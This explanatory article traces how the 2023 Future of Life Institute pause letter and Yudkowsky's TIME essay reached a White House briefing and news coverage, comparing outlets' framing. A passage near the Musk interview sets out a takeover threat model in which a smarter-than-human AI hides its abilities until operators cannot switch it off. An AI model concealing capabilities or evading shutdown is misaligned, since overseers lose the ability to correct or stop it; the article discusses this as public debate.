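# How the 2023 call to shut down frontier AI training reached the White House and the news

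## The letter and the essay of late March 2023

In the last days of March 2023, two public appeals urged a halt to training ever more powerful artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for a pause of at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), which TIME put online on the evening of 29 March, called for an indefinite, worldwide stop that states would be ready to impose by force. Less than a day later, a reporter quoted Yudkowsky to the White House press secretary, and cable channels, tabloids and technology sites picked up the essay.

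TIME introduced Yudkowsky as a decision theorist who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that he helped to found. Since 2001 he has worked on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. He is particularly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what a human mind can do.

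The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a separate nonprofit with a wider focus. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Kahn's Fortune article *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). Akhil's *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (2023) announced the letter to about 25,000 subscribers and also covered the latest United Nations climate report and an interview with a poker player.

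### Training runs, GPUs and GPT-4

Both appeals concern training, one stage in making a language model. A model such as GPT-4, which ran the paid version of ChatGPT at the time, starts as a huge array of arbitrary numbers. Computers feed it text, compare the word it predicts next with the word that actually follows, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. They repeat this over a large share of the written internet. The whole computation is called a training run. A frontier training run produces a model more powerful than any before it, which in March 2023 meant one more powerful than GPT-4.

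Training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Thousands of them wired together make a GPU cluster. People who want to slow AI down tend to target training because a frontier run needs a large number of expensive chips, usually in one place, and only a handful of companies could pay for one. Outsiders might also be able to count the chips, while ideas are nearly impossible to count.

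OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, two weeks before the letter became public. FLI wrote that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report on the model and a Microsoft paper that claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in it. Yudkowsky quoted an email of 16 March in which his partner mentioned the model's results on standardised tests alongside her daughter's lost tooth, and wrote that it was all going too fast.

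Greg Colbourn argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people worried about AI, that a half-decent appeal now, while "the shock of GPT-4 is still fresh", would do more good than a much better one two months later. He was commenting on Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), a post that linked to the letter. Another commenter thought political willingness would grow as the economic effects of AI became plainer, and was wary of using up reputation early. These commenters already cared about the subject, so their impressions don't measure public interest, but they do explain why campaigners thought they had an audience.

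### What the letter asks for

FLI asked "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

FLI wanted the labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, with outside experts auditing compliance, so that any system built under them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also asked developers and policymakers to speed up work on regulation. Its list covered new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, audits, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.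 FLI set no deadlines for these measures and named no penalty for a lab or country that ignored the pause.

FLI's letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. It also did not define "more powerful", as Kahn pointed out; he offered the rule of thumb that a model's capability had recently tended to follow its size and the number of specialised chips needed to train it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, applied the request to models "larger than GPT-4". Size is easier to check than power, but a lab with better methods can get a stronger model out of a smaller training run. FLI also stressed in the FAQs that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

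The signatories were fairly restrained about the danger itself. They asked whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda, whether to automate fulfilling jobs, whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization". The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. A footnote lists technologies that society had held back before, among them human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous). In the last paragraph, the signatories look forward to a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have.

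Early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first morning, though FLI was not yet verifying signatures. The count on FLI's page later passed 31,000.

### What the essay asks for

Yudkowsky agrees with the letter's direction but thinks it asks for too little. In the TIME essay he argues that the important threshold is AI that is smarter than humans, rather than AI that competes with them, and that a laboratory might cross it without noticing. He expects that a system built with present methods would not do what people want or care about them, and that people would lose any conflict with it. He therefore concludes that the most likely result of building superhuman AI, under anything like current conditions, is that "literally everyone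 on Earth will die".

That claim is conditional, which is easy to miss when it is quoted. Yudkowsky grants in the same paragraph that humanity could in principle survive making something much smarter than itself. He says this would take precision, preparation and new scientific insight, and he sees none of them coming. He writes that OpenAI planned to have some future AI do the alignment work and that DeepMind had no plan at all.

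Yudkowsky argues that six months is too short. More than sixty years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thinks making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. Researchers would also have to succeed on the first critical attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. The thirty-year figure is a guess by analogy. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument but thinks alignment is a much smaller problem than building AI could still settle for a far shorter halt. His case for an indefinite halt instead of a pause therefore depends a good deal on this estimate.

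Yudkowsky gives a different reason for making the shutdown worldwide. Many researchers, he writes, believe they are heading for catastrophe but stay because they think others would carry on if they quit. No single lab or country can solve this by stopping alone, so he wants the rest of humanity to impose a rule on everyone at once.

He asks for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He writes that if the United States moves first, China must be able to see that the Americans are not seeking an advantage. He asks for the shutdown of all large GPU clusters, immediate multinational agreements to keep the work from moving abroad, and tracking of every GPU sold. FLI also wanted large pools of computing power tracked. He considers one exception, for AI trained only on biological problems and not on internet text, but says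 he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

He also wants a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and wants it lowered over the years because training methods improve. Suppose *C* is the computing power a lab may use and *A* is the efficiency of its algorithms, so that its effective computing power is roughly *C* × *A*. If *A* doubles, regulators would have to halve *C* to keep the largest legal run equally effective. Yudkowsky doesn't say where the limit should start or how fast it should fall.

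To enforce the moratorium, Yudkowsky wants governments to fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the agreement, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if intelligence services find a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster. The letter contains no such proposal. He also asks nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is needed to reduce the risk from large training runs.

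Readers immediately began arguing over what he had proposed, and he posted two clarifications on Twitter. On 30 March he wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, that he had chosen to be frank about the downsides of his proposal, and that lawful force behind a treaty differs from what people ordinarily call violence. On 31 March he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He said the attack on the data centre would be conventional, the nuclear risk would come from the other side's retaliation, and he still supported the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons. He conceded to his critics that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, so an alliance ready to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He offered Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

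### Why he wrote it, and why then

Yudkowsky's essay is a reply to the letter and quotes its request in the first line. He writes that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respects those who signed. He did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". The letter also provided a news peg, a current event that gives editors a reason to run a related piece. An essay on human extinction by the research lead of a small institute would have been harder to publish a month earlier.

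His second reason was that, according to friends, people outside the AI industry tended to respond to first hearing of the extinction risk with "maybe we should not build AGI, then". In the TIME essay he calls this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years, and says that people who react so sensibly deserve to be told how bad things are, not that a six-month pause will fix them.

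The following day Yudkowsky said much the same, more bluntly, to Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a long-form interview podcast. Patel said governments were unlikely to adopt such a treaty and asked what the point had been. Yudkowsky agreed that it was unlikely. He said he had always assumed that stopping had no popular support, but his friends kept telling him otherwise, and it seemed foolish and undignified not even to try saying what ought to happen. He denied having any cleverer strategy. He also said that no one in government had contacted him in a way that suggested they understood the problem.

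Patel also objected that if current systems are not dangerous, an alarm now may seem false, and the public may not listen when GPT-6 arrives. Yudkowsky agreed that existing models were not the danger. But he did not know what GPT-5 would be able to do, and he expected each new generation to become embedded in the economy and harder to stop. He also pointed out that a limit set later would start from a more capable base. He wanted the exception for biology because he did not expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, and hoped a long halt would leave time to make people more intelligent, so that they might manage it.

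### The clock

The letter and the essay came out on the same day, about eighteen hours apart, though they are often treated as one event. The times below are US Eastern.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Date that FLI gives the letter on its website |
| 29 March, 12:04 a.m. | Link to the letter appears on the Effective Altruism Forum |
| 29 March, 6:34 a.m. | Fortune publishes its report on the letter |
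| 29 March, 6:01 p.m. | TIME publishes the essay |
| 30 March, 2:32 p.m. | White House press briefing begins |
| 30 March, about 3:16 p.m. | Reporter quotes the essay |

Stein-Perlman's post is stamped 04:04 on 29 March with no time zone. If the forum used universal time, as seems likely, the letter was public by just after midnight Eastern time. Its official date, 22 March, is a week earlier. One forum commenter wondered whether somebody had broken an embargo, which would explain a rushed release but is only a guess. Yudkowsky, writing on the 29th, refers to a letter "published today". He may have seen the text in advance, since "I refrained from signing" suggests he was invited to sign, but he doesn't say so.

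The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) shows that the briefing ran from 2:32 to 3:28 p.m. The time-coded transcript from Roll Call (2023) places the quotation from Yudkowsky 44 minutes in, about twenty-one and a quarter hours after TIME posted his essay.

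## The question at the White House briefing

On the afternoon of Thursday, 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy, the White House correspondent for Fox News, quoted Yudkowsky's essay to Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary. He did not name Yudkowsky or TIME. Their exchange about AI lasted about two and a half minutes, and Jean-Pierre announced nothing in it.

At these briefings the press secretary chooses who speaks, and her staff usually give her notes on the subjects they expect. A fluent reply therefore tends to mean that someone expected the question.

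### A late turn in a crowded briefing

Jean-Pierre opened with Evan Gershkovich, a Wall Street Journal reporter whom Russia had just detained on espionage charges that she called ridiculous. She then turned to a school shooting in Nashville three days earlier, in which three nine-year-olds died, and accused Republicans in Congress of doing nothing about guns. She also spoke about storm damage in Mississippi and the deaths of nine soldiers from Fort Campbell. According to the White House transcript, sixteen reporters took a turn before Doocy, and seven of them asked about Gershkovich. Reporters also asked about bank regulation, attacks on American troops in Syria, immigration, gun laws and a trade dispute with Mexico.

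In a timed transcript from the transcription company Rev (2023), Doocy first speaks at 43 minutes and 9 seconds, in a briefing of a little over 56 minutes. The reporter before him had asked whether Biden would throw out the first pitch at a baseball game that season, since it was Opening Day, and had called this "not a life-or-death question". Jean-Pierre agreed, and Doocy began about ten seconds later.

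When Doocy had finished, the next reporter returned to Gershkovich, saying "Sorry, a little more serious topic." The reporter may only have been apologizing for the change of mood. Still, Gershkovich was in Russian custody that afternoon, while human extinction was a forecast by someone Doocy had not named, so it isn't surprising that political reporters treated Gershkovich's detention as the more serious subject.

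### Whether the government would regulate AI

Doocy started with the letter. He said "one thousand of the world's smartest people" were warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" and wanted the government to regulate AI, and he asked whether it would.

The words about profound risks come from the letter. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine sceptical of the warning, later quoted more of the sentence, in which AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" *can* pose such risks. It is unclear whether Doocy kept the "can", because the official transcribers could not make out a word or two at that point, and Rev's version, in which AI "impose profound risks", looks like a mishearing. His figure of a thousand was about right for the first day's signatures, and "world's smartest people" was his own description.

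Doocy also left out the pause, the request in the letter's title. Regulation was on FLI's list too, so he was right to say the signatories wanted it. But nobody at the briefing mentioned six months, GPT-4 or a halt to training, and the White House never had to say what it thought of the pause.

Jean-Pierre asked whether he meant the letter from the day before. She said it raised challenges that the administration had "addressed directly" in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October. She added that a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a "cohesive" approach to the risks and opportunities of AI, and that she had nothing to announce. She recognised the letter from a single vague sentence and replied in polished policy language, so her staff had probably prepared this answer.

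The exchange did not settle whether the government would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times but never said which agency ran the process, when it would end, or whether it might lead to a law, an executive order or another report. Her later remark that she did not want to "get ahead of our findings" suggests officials were still studying the matter. Press secretaries don't normally make policy at briefings, so her caution is weak evidence of what anyone in the administration believed.

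### What the Blueprint covers

The document she cited, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), was published on 4 October 2022, five months before GPT-4. The office, which advises the president on science, had announced the project a year earlier, according to *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. When officials launched the Blueprint, they said automated systems were already doing harm. Some systems meant to help with patient care had proved unsafe or biased, and some hiring and credit algorithms had reproduced old inequities.

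The authors of the Blueprint set out five principles:

- People should have safe and effective systems.
- Algorithms should not discriminate against them.
- They should have control over their data.
- They should know when an automated system is making a decision about them, and why it came out as it did.
- They should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a human being who can put a mistake right.

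These principles apply to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2022). A program that screens job applicants is a typical example. A larger language model that is still being trained has not yet made decisions about anyone, so the Blueprint is much less relevant to the training that both FLI and Yudkowsky wanted to stop.

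The principle on safe and effective systems comes closest to their concerns. Under it, developers should test a system rigorously before deployment, identify and reduce its risks, and keep monitoring it afterwards, according to the National Law Review's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Releases Blueprint*. FLI also wanted outside experts to audit advanced systems, so Jean-Pierre had some grounds for connecting the two documents. The blueprint overlaps much less with the essay, because testing a system between training and release only helps if the system is safe during the tests, which Yudkowsky disputes.

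The Blueprint is also a non-binding white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy", according to a disclaimer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About This Document*. Doocy had asked whether the government would regulate, and Jean-Pierre's most concrete reply was to cite recommendations that companies and agencies were free to ignore.

### The extinction claim

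Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that without "an indefinite pause on AI development," "literally everyone on Earth will die." He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good.

The six-word quotation is accurate, but everything before it is Doocy's paraphrase, which differs from the essay in several ways. Doocy dropped "worldwide" and widened the essay's ban on large training runs to "AI development". He also used the word "pause", although Yudkowsky had rejected a pause as insufficient in his title. Finally, he presented Yudkowsky's expectation as the view of one expert, although Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers shared it.

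The condition changed as well. In the essay, extinction follows from *building superhuman AI under conditions like the present ones*. In Doocy's version it follows from the lack of a pause. To get from one to the other, you have to add that without a pause somebody will build such a system, and will do it before the conditions improve. Call that event *B*. If we ignore other ways for AI to kill everyone, then

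P(extinction | no halt) = P(*B* | no halt) × P(extinction | *B*).

Someone who grants Yudkowsky 90 per cent on the last term but gives *B* only a one in three chance ends up at 30 per cent. That would still be an appalling risk, but it is far from "everyone will die". Yudkowsky expects the labs to carry on and doubts that anyone will solve the safety problem in time, so Doocy's sentence is a fair summary of his overall view. But it leaves out the point where a sympathetic listener might disagree.

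Doocy gave none of Yudkowsky's reasons for the claim. He also left out the international agreements, the tracking of GPUs, the limits on computing power and the sentence about enforcement by airstrike.

In *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, published in Financial Advisor, the historian Niall Ferguson gave his readers part of the essay's argument and its call for a global moratorium. *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), a post on the website of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reduced the essay to "airstrikes" that might set off a nuclear exchange and used it to dismiss pauses of every kind.

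The reporter's question didn't mention airstrikes, which probably helped Yudkowsky that afternoon. Quoting the enforcement sentence would have meant asking whether the United States was prepared to bomb another country's data centre, and any press secretary would have wanted to reject that idea at once. But the question also left out his reasons, which probably hurt him, because viewers heard an alarming conclusion from an unnamed expert with nothing to support it.

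### Jean-Pierre's reply, and the laughter

Jean-Pierre laughed and told Doocy that his delivery was "quite something". He tried again: "It sounds crazy. But is it?"

This was the best question in the exchange because it invited the White House to say whether it thought the claim was false or plausible, or had not examined it. Jean-Pierre again cited the comprehensive process and the October Blueprint. "We have seen the letter," she said. "We understand what their concerns are."

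But Doocy was no longer asking about the letter. Its signatories had not said that everyone would die, and Yudkowsky had declined to sign it. Jean-Pierre may have taken the expert from MIRI for one of the signatories, or she may have gone back to the document her notes covered. She never acknowledged the essay as a separate appeal. The essay had been online for less than a day, and her words are not evidence that anyone at the White House had read it.

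Doocy then asked whether Biden was worried that AI "could become self-aware". Neither appeal depends on that possibility. Yudkowsky does discuss in his essay whether AI systems might be conscious, but as a moral problem about how people treat them, and he says explicitly that the danger does not depend on it. A system with no inner life could still pursue a goal that is bad for people. Films about machines that wake up and turn on their makers may have prompted the question.

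Jean-Pierre said the administration was "taking this very seriously", the closest she came to giving a view. She did not say whether Biden was worried. She then said Doocy had "just laid out" the risks "in a very dramatic way", and he asked whether anything was more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying. She twice replied "Pretty dramatic", thanked him "for the drama" and moved on.

The only question of Doocy's that she answered plainly was whether the claim was dramatic. She commented on his manner three times, and each time the subject shifted to how he had asked the question. He had a point when he objected that the drama was in the claim itself.

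The official transcript marks laughter four times. The first comes after "Would you agree that does not sound good?", so in that version the reporters were laughing at Doocy's understatement. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*, a report from a site that covers the news media, puts the first laughter one sentence earlier, right after "literally everyone on earth will die", and marks more after the joke. Rev's transcript doesn't mark any. The timing matters a little because it affects whether the reporters were laughing at Doocy's deadpan or at the warning itself. When Doocy repeated "literally everyone on earth will die" near the end, the official transcript also marks laughter directly after it.

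Doocy delivered the question as a joke, so he can't have been surprised to get a joke back. He also got a claim about human extinction into a White House briefing that had a lot of other business, and a more solemn question might not have become a clip afterwards.

### How Fox, Mediaite and The Independent reported it

Three news outlets covered the exchange quite differently. The table shows which parts of the essay each one reported, alongside what Doocy said at the briefing.

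| Part of the essay | Doocy | Fox News | Mediaite | The Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's name | No | Yes | No | No |
| Publication in TIME | No | No | No | No |
| Halt with no end date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halt to be worldwide | No | Yes | No | No |
| Extinction claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condition: superhuman AI, built under present circumstances | No | Yes | No | No |
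| Reasons for the claim | No | No | No | No |
| International agreements and limits on computing power | No | No | No | No |
| Enforcement sentence | No | No | No | No |

Fox did the most to correct its own correspondent's question. In Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, the reporters named Yudkowsky, quoted the extinction sentence with its condition attached, and explained that he thought the six-month letter understated the problem. But they focused on the politics and mentioned Jean-Pierre's laugh only in passing. They opened by describing the White House as "largely on the sidelines" of a growing debate, and contrasted its silence with calls from senators in both parties for more oversight of AI.

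Mediaite focused on the laughter. Its headline mentions a "robot apocalypse", and the article is mostly a transcript of the funny part. It begins with the extinction claim and omits both the question about regulation and Jean-Pierre's fullest answer. Without them, her line about having seen the letter reads like a reply to Yudkowsky. The article mentions the letter in one sentence, and a reader looking for the essay would have had only the institute's name to search for.

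The Independent's article, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023), contains more background and more mistakes. Asher put Doocy's paraphrase about an indefinite pause inside the quotation marks, as if the expert had written it. He wrote that Jean-Pierre said the White House had seen the letter "from the institute", but the only institute he had mentioned was MIRI. He described the actual letter later in the article and correctly credited it to FLI.

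He also reported that the White House had had a "comprehensive blueprint in place" since October. Jean-Pierre had said that a comprehensive *process* was in place, and that there was a blueprint. His wording suggested that the government already had a full plan, when it had a non-binding white paper and an unfinished review. Asher wrote that MIRI had moved to Silicon Valley out of concern that AI might become "self-aware or superintelligent". The institute worries about superintelligence, and the mention of self-awareness may have come from Doocy.

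The briefing took place on Thursday, though Mediaite and Asher both put it on Friday. The official transcript is dated 30 March, and a reporter in it refers to 1 April as "this Saturday". Jean-Pierre also told reporters that Biden would travel to Mississippi "tomorrow". She ended with "Have a great weekend", which may have caused the error.

When Fox's reporters asked Jean-Pierre for comment on AI, she referred them to the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. According to Fox News, the council signalled that it would answer quickly and then provided nothing for more than 24 hours. This claim is harder to check because Fox does not say when it asked. If it asked after the briefing, which ended at 3:28 p.m. on Thursday, the article can't have come out before Friday afternoon. But its reporters had already interviewed a senator about AI on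 Wednesday, the day the letter became public, so they may have asked before the briefing, and the article could have appeared sooner.

A government office's failure to comment within a day means little, but the referral is more interesting. At the podium, Jean-Pierre answered by citing a document from the White House science office about civil rights and consumer protection. When Fox separately asked her for comment, she referred the request to the National Security Council. Officials may have been starting to see advanced AI as a security matter, or the council may just have been handling awkward technical questions that week.

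### An op-ed that objected to the alarm

On 10 April, eleven days after the briefing, RealClearBooks published the start of an op-ed under the title *Open the AI Doors*. The op-ed, which opens with the exchange, appeared in full as *Should We Pause AI* in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The writer, who has a technical background and covers AI, described the laughter and "saw nothing to chuckle at".

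The writer objected to so extreme a claim reaching the White House, though this looks like the start of a defence of Yudkowsky. The writer was not an AI pessimist, and worried that people would take the warning seriously enough to halt a technology with great potential.

Most of the op-ed is about confusion. Experts did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it. GPT-4 already scored above the 90th percentile on many of the standardised tests that OpenAI had used because it had nothing better, so those tests would soon be useless for measuring stronger models. The meaning of "safety" was also unclear. It might mean stopping a chatbot from printing a racial slur, refusing to help plan a bank robbery, or protecting jobs, and people who used the word were often arguing about different things. The Blueprint and the essay are an example, though the op-ed doesn't mention the Blueprint.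 Jean-Pierre could answer a question about extinction with a document on discrimination and privacy partly because both subjects are called AI safety.

The case against a pause is more familiar. Some models were already free to download and run on a laptop, so stopping work would not undo the disruption they would cause. No international body could get every government to agree to a halt, and if America slowed down, its rivals would reach the most powerful systems first, leaving humanity "far less safe".

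Yudkowsky accepts part of this, since he doesn't expect governments to adopt his treaty and agrees that stopping alone achieves very little. The disagreement is about what the winner of the race gets. It is better for America to win if the winner can control the system. The op-ed leaves open whether the winner could, and whether a superhuman AI would value human flourishing or decide that people were more trouble than they were worth. If it decided people weren't worth the trouble, the nationality of the company that built it would make no difference.

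## Television and broadcast interviews

Doocy's network, Fox, had covered both appeals before the briefing. Its evening news programme reported on the letter on 29 March, and its website seems to have had a long story about the essay by the following afternoon.

### Fox before and after the briefing

On 29 March, Fox News' *Special Report* (2023) carried a segment by the correspondent Matt Finn about leaders calling for a "temporary halt" to AI development, a reference to the letter. Finn could hardly have covered the essay, because *Special Report* starts at 6 p.m. Eastern time and TIME put the essay online at 6:01. The programme also asked Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, about the letter. Fox titled that clip with his objection that foreign adversaries would develop AI to gain an advantage over the United States.

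Fox News then covered the essay in an online story whose headline mentioned Musk's letter and the extinction claim. Fox appears to have published the story on 30 March, less than three hours before the briefing began. That timing fits the text, which doesn't mention the briefing. A later story would probably have mentioned that Fox's own correspondent had read the same words to the president's press secretary.

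Doocy could have found the essay on his employer's website, and the White House transcript makes this fairly plausible. He raised the signatories, the extinction claim and self-aware AI in the same order as the Fox story, which calls Yudkowsky an "expert" in its first sentence. The story also puts "self-aware" in quotation marks in a short summary of Yudkowsky's worries, which is a likelier source for Doocy's last question than films about robots. This evidence is circumstantial, since the essay covers the same subjects and Doocy may have read it on TIME's site.

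Fox's reporters kept far more of the essay than he did. They quoted the extinction claim along with its condition, and Yudkowsky's remark that he did not mean "maybe possibly some remote chance". They explained why he thought six months was too short and reported that he wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium with no exemption for governments or militaries. They also quoted his demands to shut down the large GPU clusters and lower the limit on computing power over time, and mentioned cooperation between the United States and China. Someone who read to the end would have had a decent idea of the shutdown Yudkowsky proposed.

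Fox's account of enforcement is much worse. Fox wrote that countries should "even consider using nuclear weapons" to reduce the risk from large training runs. Yudkowsky had asked nuclear-armed allies to accept the risk of retaliation, not to use the weapons themselves. Fox also left out the conventional airstrike, which would have let readers spot the mistake. Yudkowsky may not have had Fox in mind when he issued his denial the next day, since other readers had made the same mistake.

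Fox may have written the story in a hurry. A syndicated copy in the Minster Community Post is nearly identical but says that Yudkowsky was writing for Newsweek, so it is probably an earlier version that Fox corrected. Doocy did not name a magazine.

A New York grand jury's decision to indict Donald Trump took over the news that evening, within hours of the briefing. The clips that Fox lists from the 30 March edition of *Special Report* are all about the indictment, though they aren't a full record of the programme. In one, Doocy explains that the White House had no comment.

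Later in 2023, Jessica Rosenthal interviewed Yudkowsky for the *Fox News Rundown* podcast. Fox News released the whole unedited conversation as an extra edition, saying that there had been no time for it in the weekday programmes. Fox's summary gives his view that AI could end humanity and that countries need international agreements now to keep the technology from "advancing too far". It doesn't mention an indefinite ban, GPU clusters or limits on computing power.

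The summary does raise enforcement, saying Yudkowsky believes "we may need a 'shooting war'" to stop a country that refuses to comply. This is closer to the essay than the line about nuclear weapons is, though he hoped a credible threat would make such a conflict unnecessary. Neither the summary nor the online story uses the word "airstrike".

### CNN and the broadcast networks

CNN (2023) covered the letter at about 9:45 p.m. on 29 March, near the end of *CNN Primetime*. The host, Kaitlan Collins, called it "the equivalent of a four-alarm fire" and read out three of its four questions. She skipped the one about building nonhuman minds that might replace us, which is the closest FLI comes to Yudkowsky's concern.

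Michael Smerconish, one of the other anchors, thought it was already too late for a pause because China and Russia would never cooperate. Obernolte made roughly the same objection on Fox, so viewers of two networks heard it on the first night. Nobody at the table raised Yudkowsky's idea of an enforced worldwide ban, which is meant to address this problem, though there are good reasons to doubt that governments would ever agree to one.

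The others worried about a faked video of a world leader starting a war, about programs that write code for hackers, and about ChatGPT drafting contracts. In these cases people misuse AI or trust it when they shouldn't. The essay is about a system that nobody can control, and only Collins's question about losing "control of our civilization" hinted at that danger. The segment's guest was Jordan Klepper, a comedian who had come on to talk about Trump rallies.

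An hour later, on *CNN Tonight*, CNN (2023) did tell viewers that the letter asked for six months. Alisyn Camerota then showed a discussion she had held with members of three generations, who talked mostly about phones, social media and attention spans. In the studio, one guest wanted Congress to pull the "emergency brake" because lawmakers were not ready to deal with AI. Another said technology companies were laying off their AI ethics staff. A third, who had worked at the Defense Department, brought up AI in weapons. Camerota said that people "alternately giggle because we think like its sci-fi stuff" and feel petrified. The mood in the briefing room was similar the next afternoon.

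The essay was only a few hours old when these programmes went out, so its absence means little. What the networks did afterwards is more informative, although most of the evidence consists of short programme descriptions:

| Programme | Date in 2023 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| CBS news clip | 29 March | The letter |
| *Good Morning America* (ABC) | 30 March | The letter |
| *PBS NewsHour* | 5 April | Dangers of AI in general |
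| *Amanpour and Company* (PBS) | 14 April | The AI race |

CBS (2023) said the signatories wanted time to study the risks. Good Morning America's *Tech innovators call for pause in developing AI* (2023) said they were asking companies to "pull back". In PBS NewsHour's *Potential dangers as AI grows more sophisticated and popular* (2023), Geoff Bennett spoke for about six minutes with Seth Dobrin of the Responsible AI Institute. PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2023) featured the journalist Ezra Klein, who had interviewed people on all sides of the debate.

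There is no sign that CNN, ABC, CBS or PBS gave the essay its own segment in its first two weeks. Somebody may have mentioned it in passing, because broadcast descriptions of one or two sentences omit most of what people say on air. MSNBC and the BBC may have treated it differently.

A likely reason for the difference is that famous people signed the letter. ABC and CBS both began their descriptions of it with Musk and Wozniak, and Fox put Musk in the headline even of a story about Yudkowsky. The letter was also an easier story for presenters to tell. On public radio the following week, Ira Flatow of Science Friday compared it to 1975, when scientists halted their own work on recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering, and met at Asilomar in California to draw up voluntary safety guidelines. The comparison suits the letter but not the essay, in which governments would stop researchers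 whether they agreed or not.

### Musk on Tucker Carlson's programme

Two weeks after the briefing, Tucker Carlson, then Fox's best-known prime-time host, interviewed Musk. The interview took place on 13 April, according to a photo caption in *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Fox aired it in two parts on 17 and 18 April.

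Musk told Carlson that AI was more dangerous than badly designed aircraft or badly built cars because it could destroy civilization. He said the probability was "non-trivial", however small one thought it was (Halon, 2023, *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*). This is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, and it leads to a weaker remedy. If disaster is only possible, it makes sense to appoint a regulator and continue with care. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is the most likely result, in which case a regulator who lets the work continue would only delay it. Musk said he was a "big fan" of regulation. Neither report shows him arguing for the six-month pause, although he had signed the letter calling for it.

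Musk was in an awkward position to argue for a pause. He told Carlson that he planned to build a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT, and the Associated Press found that he had formed a company named X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter. He argued that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. Even if that is right, his plan assumes that developers can choose what a very capable system wants, and Yudkowsky's main point is that nobody knows how to do that.

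The interview did raise an idea similar to the one in the enforcement sentence. Halon wrote that "pundits and others" had suggested blowing up AI server farms as a last resort if the technology escaped human control. Musk said that he wasn't suggesting this "right now", but that the government should perhaps be able to cut power to the server farms. He said "some kind of hardware off switch" would be useful if software commands stopped working.

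Musk's proposal differs from Yudkowsky's, although both involve disabling data centres. Musk described an emergency measure against a system that had already gone wrong, which a government could take at home without bombing anyone. Yudkowsky wanted to stop a foreign data centre before anybody trained a dangerous system there. He doubts that an off switch would work in time, because a system smarter than its operators would hide its abilities until they could no longer stop it. Musk's plan depends on people noticing the problem early, so it fails if Yudkowsky is right.

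### Yudkowsky's own interviews

Yudkowsky began addressing a wider audience before the essay. A TIME profile (2023) traces this to 1 April 2022, when he announced that MIRI was changing its mission to "Death With Dignity" and put the chances of human survival at zero. He no longer expected anyone to make advanced AI safe, so he decided to try telling people not to build it.

In February 2023 Yudkowsky went on *Bankless*, a podcast about cryptocurrency. The hosts asked first about ChatGPT and eventually about whether anyone could prevent the end of humanity. One of them suggested that listeners who take existential crises badly might prefer another episode. He told TIME that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened, "so I doubled down on that."

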